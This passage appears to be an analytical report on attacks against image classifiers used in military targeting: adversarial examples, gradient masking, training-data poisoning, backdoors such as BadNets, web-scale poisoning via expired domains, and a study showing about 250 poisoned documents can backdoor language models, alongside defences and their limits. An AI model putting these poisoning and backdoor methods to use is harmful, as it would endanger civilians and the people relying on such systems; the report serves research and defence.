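A classifier's accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on its robustness, because a better search may find changes that earlier ones missed. Establishing a lower limit requires a proof. For one small network on the leaderboard, a proof guarantees the correct label on 32.24% of pictures under any permitted alteration, and the strongest attack left 32.64% correctly labeled. These limits are close, but the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

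### Attacks on a secret model

An attacker needs a model's parameters to calculate a gradient, and an army will normally keep them secret. The attacker can get around this with a transfer attack. He collects or generates pictures like those the hidden model probably learned from, and trains a substitute model on them. He then uses the substitute to calculate how to alter a picture, and presents the altered picture to the hidden model.

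Szegedy and colleagues tested whether image changes built to fool one classifier would also fool others, using several models trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Changes built for a network with two layers of 200 units always worked on that network, but they caused errors 20.3% of the time on a similar network with layers of 100 units. Changes built for the smaller network caused errors in the larger one 6.6% of the time. These rates are low, but larger random noise caused no errors in either network. Bigger changes carried over better. Those built for one heavily constrained linear classifier were more than twice the size, and they caused error rates of 34% to 76% in the other five models. A fairly large share of the changes also carried over between networks trained on separate halves of the collection.

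The choice of substitute network can also matter. Goodfellow and colleagues found that changes built on an ordinary network produced a 19.6% error rate in a network trained on adversarial examples, while changes built on the adversarially trained network produced a 40.9% error rate in the ordinary one. Part of that difference must come from the ordinary network being more vulnerable to altered images.

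The other way is a query attack, which uses the hidden model's outputs instead of a substitute. The attacker submits several versions of a picture, checks each one's score for the wanted label, keeps the best, and makes new variations on those. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, created test images with a search of this type, trying 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds, or at most 11,000 images per attempt. The survey by He and colleagues lists a commercial image-labelling service that charged $1,300 per million queries, so 11,000 would cost about $14. The greater risk for the attacker is that thousands of similar submissions will attract attention, and He and colleagues note that attackers try to reduce the number for this reason. An attacker can also train a substitute on the outputs and then calculate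 gradients on the substitute.

An enemy might be able to mount a query attack on a military classifier if it captured a working device, or if the army had licensed a model that outsiders can also use. Otherwise the enemy has to rely on transfer, using a substitute model that resembles its target less than the substitutes in these experiments did.

### Defences that failed under better tests

Defensive distillation is a defence that retrains a network on the probabilities that an earlier version of it produced. It seemed to stop the attacks of its day. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed that it did so by greatly increasing the raw scores that go into the softmax. If raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become 400, 200 and 20, for example, the computer rounds the probabilities to exactly 1, 0 and 0. A tiny change to the picture does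 not change these probabilities, so the gradient is zero and the attacker cannot use it to work out how to alter the picture. Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and obtained the label they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

Researchers call this problem gradient masking. The weakness is still there, but the usual calculation can't find it. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), another survey, describes a symptom of it in which networks trained on single-step attacks resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones. A white-box attacker can always use the black-box attack too, so a network that was really resistant could not show this pattern. An attack by Carlini and Wagner also got past ten methods for detecting altered pictures, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*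 (2018).

RobustBench was a response to such failures. It runs the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on every entry. Three use gradients, and the other is a query attack. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, cites a large study in which AutoAttack found weaknesses that almost all of the original evaluations had missed. Four published defences for CIFAR-10, two of which had passed peer review at leading conferences, now have accuracies under attack of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%, compared with 0.0% for an ordinary, undefended network.

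AutoAttack can also overrate a defence. One network scored 18.50% under AutoAttack but only 7.40% under a query attack restarted 30 times. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers attacked it with image changes generated on the network it was based on. RobustBench also restricts defences that make random choices or run an optimisation for every picture, because these often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Automated checks may catch some of the remaining cases. One in *Auto-ART* (2026) flagged gradient masking in 11 of 12 configurations known to have it, although with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

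### Adversarial training and what it costs

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right labels for the altered pictures. In symbols, the developer tries to

choose θ to minimise the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y)

where δ (delta) is the change to a picture, and the maximum is over all changes that alter no number by more than ε. Nobody can calculate this maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with an iterated attack. The ImageNet models that Reznik and colleagues studied had trained against attacks of three moves, which means about four gradient calculations per training step instead of one.

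The protection depends on the size of change used in training. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that an MNIST network trained with a limit of 0.3 could not be successfully retrained with a larger one. Training must fail at some point because, at a limit of 0.5, an attacker can erase the digit by turning every black or white pixel the same grey. For CIFAR-10, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an accuracy under attack of 47% at eight brightness steps, 33% at twelve, 22% at sixteen and 11% at thirty-two.

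The best attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 has nevertheless risen on RobustBench, from 44.04% for the 2017 network to 65.87% for one from 2020 and 73.71% for the current leader, from 2024. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that no model on the leaderboard is newer than 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere. The table gives the gap between clean and attacked accuracy for an ordinary network and for the leading robust ones. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 labels.

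| Model | Limit (brightness steps) | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8 | 94.78% | 0.0% | 94.8 | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, leading robust | 8 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0 | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100, leading robust | 8 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.6 | RobustBench |
| ImageNet, leading robust | 4 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 16.7 | Bunzel |

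The ImageNet figure may be slightly too high. It comes from testing a design called MeanSparse with AutoAttack alone, and a stronger attack lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 version of MeanSparse from 75.28% to 73.10%.

The gap of about one point in clean accuracy between the first two rows understates the loss from robustness, because the ordinary network there is much smaller than the robust one, which also trained on 300 million synthetic pictures. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison is right 99.5% of the time. Bunzel matched robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, and found an average loss in clean accuracy of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable, because all 30 of those networks had an exact match, while most of the CIFAR matches were approximate.

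Because adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean pictures, its value depends on how often an enemy alters the pictures. The 30 robust ImageNet networks averaged 73.1% accuracy on clean pictures and 46.7% on attacked ones. Their ordinary counterparts would average about 81.6% on clean pictures. If the ordinary networks get every attacked picture wrong, as the ordinary CIFAR-10 network does, the robust networks give more right labels overall only when the enemy alters more than about 15% of the pictures. Below that share, the robust networks make more errors, and some of the extra errors would probably be false positives. This calculation treats all errors as equal, which favours the ordinary networks, since an attacker would choose the pictures that matter most.

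### How far robust models are from human judgement

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind the leading CIFAR-10 network, reports a small study in which people labelled about 90% of attacked pictures correctly. They missed the rest mainly because the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Extrapolating from smaller models, the paper estimates that current methods would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to match human performance, which would take 25,000 top-end chips some 3,000 years. An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong, and a better method would make it irrelevant, but it suggests that more computing power alone will not solve the problem.

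Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust models place the boundaries between categories where people do. They compared four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two at a time, and searched for images that the two labelled differently with high confidence. An image generator produced the candidates, so they did not have to be slight alterations of existing photographs. The labels came from a list of eight, including "garbage truck", "container ship" and "military plane". Sixty people then each chose between the two labels for a share of the 1,008 images, and ten people judged each image.

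The majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's answer about 86% of the time. Each of the four classifiers predicted it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images built to make that classifier disagree with another. The design explains much of this result, because exactly one of the two opposing classifiers must agree with any given person on each image, so the average has to be 50%. The result is still informative because none of the four did noticeably better than the others. Seventeen other robust models that played no part in making the images provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

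In 252 of the images, the contested labels were "military plane" and a harmless object such as "garbage truck". People mostly agreed on what these images showed, so one of two robust classifiers was usually confident in a label that most people rejected. The search used only the models' scores, so it would also work on a hosted model that returns scores.

### Models that take pictures and text

CLIP, which matches pictures to captions, converts a picture and each possible caption into lists of numbers, then picks the caption whose list is closest to the picture's. A user can add a label such as "a photo of an ambulance" by typing it. An attacker can likewise choose any caption and use the gradient to move a picture closer to it. In a 2026 estimate by Salvatore and colleagues, a caption of random letters had as large a region as a sensible one, which suggests that an attacker could make CLIP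 choose almost any caption.

Defences for these models are at an early stage. *ATAC* (2025) tries to correct CLIP's output as each picture arrives, without retraining the model. It reports large gains against AutoAttack and other attacks at limits of one and four brightness steps, with almost no loss on unaltered pictures. In some tests, accuracy on attacked pictures even exceeded CLIP's clean accuracy. This is suspicious because an attacker can always leave a picture unaltered, so true worst-case accuracy cannot be higher than clean accuracy. If the correction hardly changed clean accuracy, the attacks probably were not the strongest ones possible against CLIP and the correction together. Many earlier defences also looked good because they were not tested against the strongest attacks.

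### Overhead pictures, radar and people

The experiments above used digits, ordinary photographs and generated images, so their numerical results do not apply directly to pictures from drones, satellites or radar. But the gradient calculation works on any grid of numbers, including a synthetic aperture radar image, which a computer builds from the echoes of many radio pulses. An attacker with the model's parameters could calculate a damaging change to such an image in the same way. The size of the change needed would have to be determined separately for each type of sensor and model.

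Overhead images differ from ordinary photographs mainly in how few pixels each object covers. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a car is about 15 pixels long and 6 wide, which gives 270 numbers in colour. The advantage of an aligned change over random noise grows with the square root of that count, so an attacker who can alter only those pixels has an advantage of about 16, against 388 for a full ImageNet photograph. The attacker may not need to stay within the car's pixels, because networks also use the surroundings, and the classifier has less information to work with when the object is small. The low pixel count makes an attack harder while the other two effects make it easier, and only measurements on real overhead images could show which influence is stronger.

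A person seen from above at that resolution is only about two pixels across, so a system that labels individuals needs a closer view, such as one from a low-flying drone. Such a system would usually be an object detector. Reznik and colleagues mention related work in which a similar search through an image generator produced natural-looking attacks on detectors without access to their gradients. An attacker therefore doesn't always need a detector's parameters, but this result doesn't show that an attacker could change "civilian" to "fighter".

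### The attacker who can edit the file

In all of these experiments, the attacker can edit the file just before the classifier reads it. This is realistic for a picture that the attacker publishes himself, if a decision-support system later collects it from social media. Even then, the website may resize and compress the picture, which could remove the faintest changes. To alter images from a drone's camera, the attacker would have to break into the video link or the onboard computer.

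The standard scores also count any wrong label as a success for the attacker, so an attacked accuracy of 62% does not mean that an attacker could make the network label the other 38% of pictures "fighter". The ostrich images and the attack on defensive distillation show that an attacker who has the parameters can choose the label when the network is weak or undefended. But none of the studies described here tested whether an attack could cause a false positive on a person. MNIST contains only digits, CIFAR-10 has no label for people, and the closest result in any of the studies involved the labels "military plane" and "garbage truck".

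## Laboratory experiments on poisoned training data

In a poisoning experiment, researchers corrupt part of a training set, train a model on it, and compare the result with a model trained on clean data. They measure whether the poisoning causes the intended error and how much the model's other answers change, because a developer who sees accuracy fall will probably look for a cause. An attacker may want to lower accuracy in general, change the model's label for one chosen picture, cause errors on one group of cases, or plant a backdoor. These aims vary greatly in how hard they are to achieve and how likely the developer is to notice.

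### Lowering overall accuracy

The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker puts wrong labels on ordinary pictures so that the model learns wrong answers.

In *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) trained object detectors on 1,456 photographs of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks from public sources. In some versions of the training set, they relabelled every object in a share of the pictures as "military truck" and pasted a small pattern into those pictures to try to plant a backdoor. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of a detector's labels that are right with the share of real objects it finds. On unaltered pictures, the YOLOv10 detector scored 94.9 after clean training. Its average score fell to 90.3 when they poisoned 20% of the training pictures, 83.3 at 30% and 69.2 at 40%.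 They think the wrong labels caused most of this drop.

Carefully designed poison can do more damage with fewer altered examples. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, cite a 2017 result by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang in which changing 3% of the training set cut accuracy by 11% despite strong defences. A developer would notice a loss of that size as soon as they tested the model on correctly labelled pictures. This kind of poisoning might delay or discredit a military system, but an army that tests its models is unlikely to install the poisoned one.

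### Changing the label of one picture

If the attacker controls the labels, he can add the chosen picture itself to the training set with the wrong label, and the model will probably memorise it. Shafahi and colleagues asked what he could do if honest experts label everything. Their method, feature collision, relies on the fact that a network turns a picture into a list of features before its last layer chooses a label. Let f(x) be that list for a picture x, let t be the target picture that the attacker wants mislabelled, and let b be an ordinary picture with the label he wants t to receive. The attacker starts from b and searches for the x that minimises

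‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the features of x towards those of the target t, the second keeps x looking like b, and β sets the balance between them. If t shows a fish and b shows a dog, the result looks like a dog to a person and like the fish to the network. An expert correctly labels it "dog", and it goes into the training set. To fit that label, training shifts the boundary between dogs and fish until the poisoned picture is on the dog side. The unaltered target has almost the same features, so it usually ends up on the dog side too.

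Shafahi and colleagues tested poisoning on a network already trained to extract features, retraining only its last layer on 1,800 clean pictures of dogs and fish plus one poisoned picture. They repeated the experiment 1,099 times with a different target each time, and the network mislabeled the target every time. Its median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%, while overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The attack also worked when no pixel value in the poisoned picture changed by more than two brightness steps. The researchers explain that the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the 1,801 training pictures, so it could fit any set of labels, including the poisoned picture's.

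Retraining the whole network made the attack much harder. In one test on CIFAR-10, a single poisoned picture failed because the early layers learned to separate it from the target. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into 50 different poisoned pictures. The attack then got birds labelled "dog" about 60% of the time. It got aeroplanes labelled "frog" 53% of the time when the targets were chosen at random, and 70% of the time when they were the aeroplanes that the clean model had labelled correctly but with the least confidence.

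### The same attacks under common conditions

Earlier studies had tested these attacks with different networks, training methods and limits on how much a picture could change. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) recreated the original tests of four attacks and then altered one condition at a time. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% when they added data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly flipping and cropping training pictures. A related attack, convex polytope, surrounds the target with several poisoned pictures whose features average out to the target's. The same change reduced its success rate from 88% to 19%.

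They then ran six attacks on CIFAR-10 with the same networks and a limit of eight brightness steps. The poisoned pictures made up 1% of the training set, and each figure below averages 100 trials. In the two middle columns, only the last layer learned from poisoned data. The attacker either had the victim's network or had to build the poison on a different one.

| Attack | Original setting | Last layer, known network | Last layer, unknown network | Whole network from scratch |
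|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | not recreated | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | not recreated | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

No attack succeeded more than 10% of the time against an unknown network, and some of the lowest figures may reflect ordinary mistakes that the model would have made without any poison. Bullseye polytope succeeded more often against a known network, as did Witches' Brew against a network trained from scratch. Witches' Brew alters training pictures so that learning from them moves the network's parameters in the same direction as learning the wrong label for the target would. On TinyImageNet, a collection of pictures with 200 labels, bullseye polytope succeeded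 44% of the time and Witches' Brew 32% when the network was trained from scratch, although that test had only 25 trials.

These attacks target one exact picture, which makes them hard to use against cameras in the field. When Schwarzschild and colleagues merely mirrored the target from left to right, the success rate of feature collision fell to 7%. An attacker who wanted a drone to mislabel a particular person would have to know almost exactly what its camera would record months later. The attacker could more easily anticipate the image if it already existed, as with a passport photograph or an archived satellite image.

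### Why some pictures are easier to poison

Poisoning attacks succeed much more often on some targets than on others. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the Witches' Brew attack on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes. They tried to make a model misclassify each picture as each of the nine other labels, with eight trials per label, and poisoned 1% of the training data. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack succeeded in every trial for 59% of the combinations of picture and label, and in less than 40% of trials for 17% of them.

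This average is far above the 26% that Schwarzschild and colleagues reported for the same attack, probably because Xu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the training set, the network's design and the training method. An enemy trying to poison a secret military model would be closer to the weaker attacker in Schwarzschild and colleagues' study.

Xu and colleagues suspected that a picture is easy to poison if it is hard for a model to learn. They trained clean models from 100 random starting points, checked each picture after each of 40 rounds of training, and recorded how often the label was right. A picture that switches between labels during training lies close to the boundary between them, so a small change can move it to the other side. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 aeroplanes that clean models labelled correctly most often, and 94% of the time on the 50 they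 labelled correctly least often. Some of that 94% may not be due to the poison, because clean models already gave many of the hard pictures the label that the attacker wanted. Across all ten kinds of object, this was true of 1,135 of 9,000 combinations, which Xu and colleagues removed from a later comparison.

The attack's success also depends on the label the attacker wants. With those combinations removed, the success rate ranged from 57% to 74% for aeroplanes and from 60% to 84% for birds, depending on the new label. The finished model's confidence did not indicate which pictures were vulnerable. In one test, models were more than 99.8% confident about both the resistant and the vulnerable aeroplanes, but the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the resistant ones and 91% on the vulnerable ones. A developer therefore needs records from throughout training to find the vulnerable pictures.

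The method did not work on TinyImageNet, where the pictures that clean models misclassified most often were the hardest to poison in three of four tests. Xu and colleagues attribute this to noisy training records, caused by having only 500 training pictures per label. A military collection may well have the same problem. If the CIFAR-10 pattern does hold, civilians whose vehicles or surroundings are rare in the training data would be the most exposed. A model is more likely to make mistakes about them even without an attack.

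### Harming one group

In subpopulation poisoning, the attacker targets every member of a group, including members he has never seen. He does not have to predict a particular picture or alter anything when the model is in use. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who can only add samples to the training set. He does not know the other samples or the finished model's parameters, but he has similar data and can train a comparable model.

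The attacker first chooses a group. If his data record traits such as age or colour, he can select everyone who shares certain traits. Otherwise, he runs his pictures through his own model, takes the features from a late layer, and uses a standard clustering program to sort the pictures by similarity into, say, 100 groups. He then gives pictures of the chosen group the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. If the training data already contain m pictures of the group and he adds αm more, then α = 1 means one mislabelled picture for each correctly labelled one.

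The attack relies on the model's ability to learn exceptions. A flexible network can learn that most small grey birds are sparrows but that those with a white wing bar have another name. If the training data mislabel the birds with a wing bar, the network can learn the false name without changing its answers about sparrows. The mislabeled group therefore needs to be distinct enough for the model to separate it from everything else.

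Jagielski and colleagues define target damage as the rise in the error rate on new members of the targeted group, and collateral damage as the rise on everything else. Suppose a birdwatching app trains on 50,000 photographs, 100 of which show white blackbirds, and an attacker adds 100 more photographs of white blackbirds labelled "dove". If errors on white blackbirds rise from 10% to 70%, the target damage is 60 points. The group makes up 0.2% of the photographs, so if nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.12 points, which is less than the difference that could easily arise between two training runs on unpoisoned data.

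The largest effects came from a network pretrained on ImageNet, with all its layers then retrained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. With one false example for each true one, errors in the worst affected of 100 groups rose by 74 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives the number of added pictures as 126, while its results list an average group size of 144, so the poison was about 0.5% to 0.6% of the training set. Errors in the five worst affected groups rose by an average of 62 points, while errors on other pictures rose by 1.3 points. Since each group was less than 1% of the data, overall accuracy fell by less than two points from 86.3%.

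These figures describe the groups that were most vulnerable. An attacker who only wants to embarrass the developer can look for such a group, but one who wants to harm particular people cannot choose how vulnerable they are. The closest test of the second case used UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, with a network that labelled each face as male or female. Jagielski and colleagues chose groups by race and age. Accuracy fell from 100% to 60% for one group of Latino and Middle Eastern people, and by 15 points for white people aged 30 to 45. The 40-point fall was exactly the same at three doses of poison, which suggests that the group had very few test pictures. At the highest dose, accuracy fell by an average of 19 points across the five worst affected groups.

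The network was trained only on images labeled by sex, but the attack worked on groups that the attacker had defined by race and age. A group can therefore be vulnerable even if the training data doesn't identify it, as long as its members look similar enough for the model to learn the resemblance. The attack had similar results on census records and film reviews. When the task was to predict from census records who earned more than $50,000 a year, accuracy for Black women whose highest qualification was a high school diploma fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

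More capable models were often easier to poison. When Jagielski and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the face network, errors rose by 13 points in the five worst affected of the automatically chosen groups. When they retrained every layer, accuracy without poisoning improved from 84.6% to 96.3%, but the damage increased to 38 points, with an average of 38 false pictures per group. They suggest that larger models learn more specific rules for each group. If so, replacing a simple classifier with a better one may increase the risk from poisoning.

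The attack was much weaker when the attacker did not know the victim's model and used a different network to choose the groups. On CIFAR-10, the damage to the five worst affected groups fell from 62 points to about 16, and doubling the amount of poisoned data made hardly any difference. A 16-point loss is still serious for a small group, and it is a better guide than the 62-point figure to what an outsider could do to a military model.

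Jagielski and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success on CIFAR-10, so the results do not show how often the attacker got the intended label. The face experiments had only two labels, so every error produced the intended one. The same would be true of a system that sorted people into "civilian" and "fighter". None of the experiments used such labels or overhead pictures, but the method does not depend on what the labels mean. The most uncertain point is whether the civilians an attacker wants to harm look distinct to the model. Ambulances of one design probably do, but farmers as a group may not.

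The attacker must also be able to attach false labels. He might work for the company that annotates the pictures, or the developer might take labels from captions that anyone can write. If independent experts check every label, they should easily spot many pictures of white blackbirds labeled "dove".

### Planting a backdoor

The pattern that triggers a backdoor predicts the attacker's label perfectly during training, so the model learns to give it great weight.

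In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that companies that pay someone else to train their models can receive models with hidden backdoors. After a trial with handwritten digits, they trained a classifier of American street signs to read a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed limit. The customer's own tests would not reveal the backdoor, because the networks with backdoors were as accurate on ordinary pictures as the best networks without them. When they retrained the street sign network for another task, as a customer might, the backdoor remained, and the sticker lowered accuracy by 25% on average.

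Gu and colleagues gave the attacker control of the whole training process. Backdoors are much less reliable when the attacker can only make small changes to correctly labelled pictures. In the common tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the two backdoor attacks succeeded no more than 10% of the time, and success depended strongly on the size of the trigger. A larger trigger works better but is easier for people to see.

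To use a backdoor against a civilian, the attacker would have to put the trigger on the civilian's vehicle or house, or choose a trigger that civilians already have. If the trigger were a common kind of roof rack, for example, the attack would amount to subpopulation poisoning, and ordinary test pictures containing the roof rack could reveal it.

### A test on military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues considered which kinds of poisoning might work against an armed force. They rejected attacks that add invisible noise to the images a model receives in use, because armies protect their cameras and data with strict security. They also thought thorough testing would reveal a model that failed completely on one class of object without a trigger. This argument does not rule out subpopulation poisoning, since a model can fail on a small group within a class while doing well on the class as a whole.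 The researchers settled on visible patches, which an enemy could print and attach to a tank or a building.

The researchers poisoned each picture by pasting in a colourful square and changing the label of every object to "military truck". The squares were 10 to 50 pixels wide, in pictures of 320 by 320 pixels. After training the detectors, the researchers measured how often they classified objects in test pictures containing a square as military trucks. With 20% of the training pictures poisoned, the attack succeeded on YOLOv10 5% to 10% of the time, depending on the square. The success rate was 17% to 39% with 30% poisoned, and 37% to 50% with 40% poisoned. The highest rate against YOLOv3, an older detector, was 52%. An earlier study of the same attack had reported success rates of 49% and 76% on two large collections of everyday photographs with 30% poisoned.

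The patch may have contributed little to this. In many cases, the detectors mislabelled clean pictures as military trucks at least as often as patched ones. Patch size also had no consistent effect, although one would expect it to if the detectors were reacting to the patch. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that the mislabelled training data probably caused most of the errors.

That failure is more informative about false positives than a success would have been, because a detector trained on enough wrong labels will detect military trucks where there are none, even without a patch in the scene. Some of those errors presumably involved civilian cars, though the results don't separate cars from tanks. The doses that produced many errors also clearly worsened overall performance, so ordinary testing would have revealed the problem. The pictures are also a poor substitute for drone footage because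 they were few, mostly taken from the ground, and chosen from public sources.

The study also includes AutoDetect, a program that looks for patches in training pictures before anyone uses them. It relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture, then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder was trained on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds streets and trees fairly well but unfamiliar patterns badly. AutoDetect slides a small window over the picture, averages the rebuilding error inside it at each position, and flags the picture if the highest average is much higher than usual for clean pictures. The developer needs a small set of clean pictures for comparison, and 99 were enough for the military vehicles.

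Liezenga and colleagues rate each method by the chance that it gives a poisoned picture a higher score than a clean one, so guessing would get 0.5. With patches 25 pixels wide, AutoDetect reached 0.941 on the military vehicles and 0.965 and 0.970 on two collections of everyday photographs. A rival method, PAD, reached 0.902, 0.633 and 0.725 on the same three sets. Most of the methods they borrowed from factory inspection did no better than guessing, probably because they are designed for pictures that all show nearly the same thing.

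AutoDetect's score on everyday photographs, with its usual window, fell to 0.527 for 15-pixel-wide patches and 0.503 for 10-pixel-wide patches. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that patches this small can poison a model, but in their own tests with 30% of the data poisoned, the highest success rates came from a 10-pixel patch on YOLOv10 and a 15-pixel patch on YOLOv3. If the wrong labels caused those errors, finding the patches would matter less than checking the labels, which AutoDetect does not do.

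Half the pictures in these detection tests contained a patch, and few real collections would be so heavily poisoned. AutoDetect correctly classified 95% of the pictures in one collection. If it were equally accurate on clean and poisoned pictures, it would flag 95 of the 100 poisoned pictures in a set of 10,000, along with 495 clean ones. A person could check those 590 by hand. Liezenga and colleagues did not remove the flagged pictures and retrain the detectors, so they don't know how much protection AutoDetect would give.

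### Getting poison into the training set

These experiments start with the poison already in the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could put it there. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If the owner of a website lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures at the old addresses to developers who download the collection later. Carlini and colleagues found that for many popular collections, an attacker could buy enough expired names to control what they call a "modest fraction" of the data. They also looked for signs that someone was already doing this and found none.

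The caption stays in the list when the picture at the address changes. An attacker can therefore find an address with the caption he wants and put any picture there. This has the same effect as label flipping but requires no access to the labels. Other attacks are even simpler. Jagielski and colleagues note that OpenAI trained its GPT-2 language model on web pages that at least three users of the discussion site Reddit had engaged with, so a few accounts would have been enough to add a page.

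Military developers have their own footage, but Liezenga and colleagues say that armed forces are starting to use public datasets and models that others have already trained, because building everything themselves takes too long or is impossible. Poison in public data could then reach a military system through a model that someone else trained. How much of it would survive the military's further training depends on the attack, but the street sign backdoor suggests that some would.

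A stranger may need to poison only a small amount of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic planted a backdoor with a harmless effect in language models. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 250 poisoned documents worked similarly well at every size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If each document were 1,000 tokens long, the poison would be 0.004% of the smallest training set and 0.0001% of the largest.

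A likely reason is that a rare trigger hardly appears in clean data, so adding clean text gives the model no evidence against the false lesson. In subpopulation poisoning, however, genuine pictures of the group would contradict the false ones, so the number of false pictures has to grow with the size of the group, though not with the size of the whole collection. In both cases, the percentage of poisoned data is a poor measure of danger. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded the same about image classifiers. When they kept the share of poison at 1% and changed the size of the training set, the attacks did not get consistently stronger or weaker.

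The experiment does not justify applying the figure of 250 directly to a military image classifier, because it concerned text and a trigger that the attacker supplies, and it did not try to change how a model labels people. It does weaken the argument that a very large training set is safe because an attacker can control only a tiny part of it.

### Filtering, provenance and retraining

Filters that look for suspicious samples have had mixed results. Jagielski and colleagues tested one called TRIM, which trains a model, discards the samples that fit it worst, and repeats the process. They gave it the exact number of poisoned samples to remove, which a real developer would not know. On the face network with only its last layer retrained, TRIM reduced the damage to the worst affected group from 48 points to zero, and to the next worst from 31 points to 6. For another group, the damage rose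 from 24 points to 26. A similar filter, SEVER, was just as inconsistent.

The researchers explain the failures with a small artificial example of three groups, each with 20 honest samples, where the attacker adds 30 false samples to one group. The false samples outnumber the honest ones in that group, so the model learns the false label. The group's honest samples then fit the model worst, so TRIM discards them. Rare groups are especially vulnerable because a few false pictures are enough to outnumber the true ones.

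Two filters designed for backdoors did little better. Activation clustering found every poisoned picture of faces, but it removed 25.7% of the training set, including a lot of clean data, and the damage to the group fell only from 22 points to 19. Spectral signatures found 45% of the poison, and the damage rose to 29 points. A filter's detection rate therefore doesn't show how well it protects the group. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that purely automatic methods cannot protect certain kinds of learner that decide group by group, and they suggest testing on a varied set of carefully labelled pictures instead. The developer would have to think of the right groups beforehand, and for a military classifier, ambulances, aid convoys and farm vehicles are obvious candidates.

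Developers can keep provenance records, which show where each picture came from and who labelled it. They can also store a digital fingerprint of each picture and reject any download that does not match, which should stop the attack through expired domain names. This check would not help if the picture was already poisoned when the fingerprint was made, or if a trusted annotator was dishonest. None of these studies measured how much provenance records reduce poisoning, so the argument for keeping them is based on how the attacks work.

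Retraining can help or hurt, depending on the attack. Shafahi and colleagues found that a single poisoned picture could succeed when only the last layer was retrained, but failed when every layer was retrained. For the face network, retraining every layer on poisoned data nearly tripled the damage to the worst affected groups. The backdoor in the street sign classifier survived retraining for a new task. A developer who knows which samples are poisoned can train a new model without them, but the filters tested so far often fail to identify those samples.

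## Experiments that give deepfakes to machines

A deepfake can mislead a targeting system even if the classifier learned from clean data and makes no mistakes. None of the published experiments described here used a deepfake to make a targeting classifier label a civilian as a fighter. Nearly all test software that separates genuine from generated material. They show how well an army could screen what it collects, but not what its classifiers would do with a fake that got through.

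### A correct label on a false picture

Unlike most adversarial examples, a deepfake can mislead even when a model labels it correctly. For example, someone could edit an aerial photograph of a real farm to add a rocket launcher beside the barn. An object detector would be correct to label the object "rocket launcher", but if other software passes on the farm's coordinates, a family's home could end up on a list of possible targets.

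A picture of an invented farm would not put anyone in danger, because nobody lives there. To harm a particular person, the forger has to tie the fake to a real place, face or voice. Edited pictures of real places are more relevant to false positives than invented landscapes, but they are easier to check. An analyst could compare an edited picture of a real farm with a satellite image from the same day, although the absence of a launcher in the satellite image would not prove the picture fake, since launchers move.

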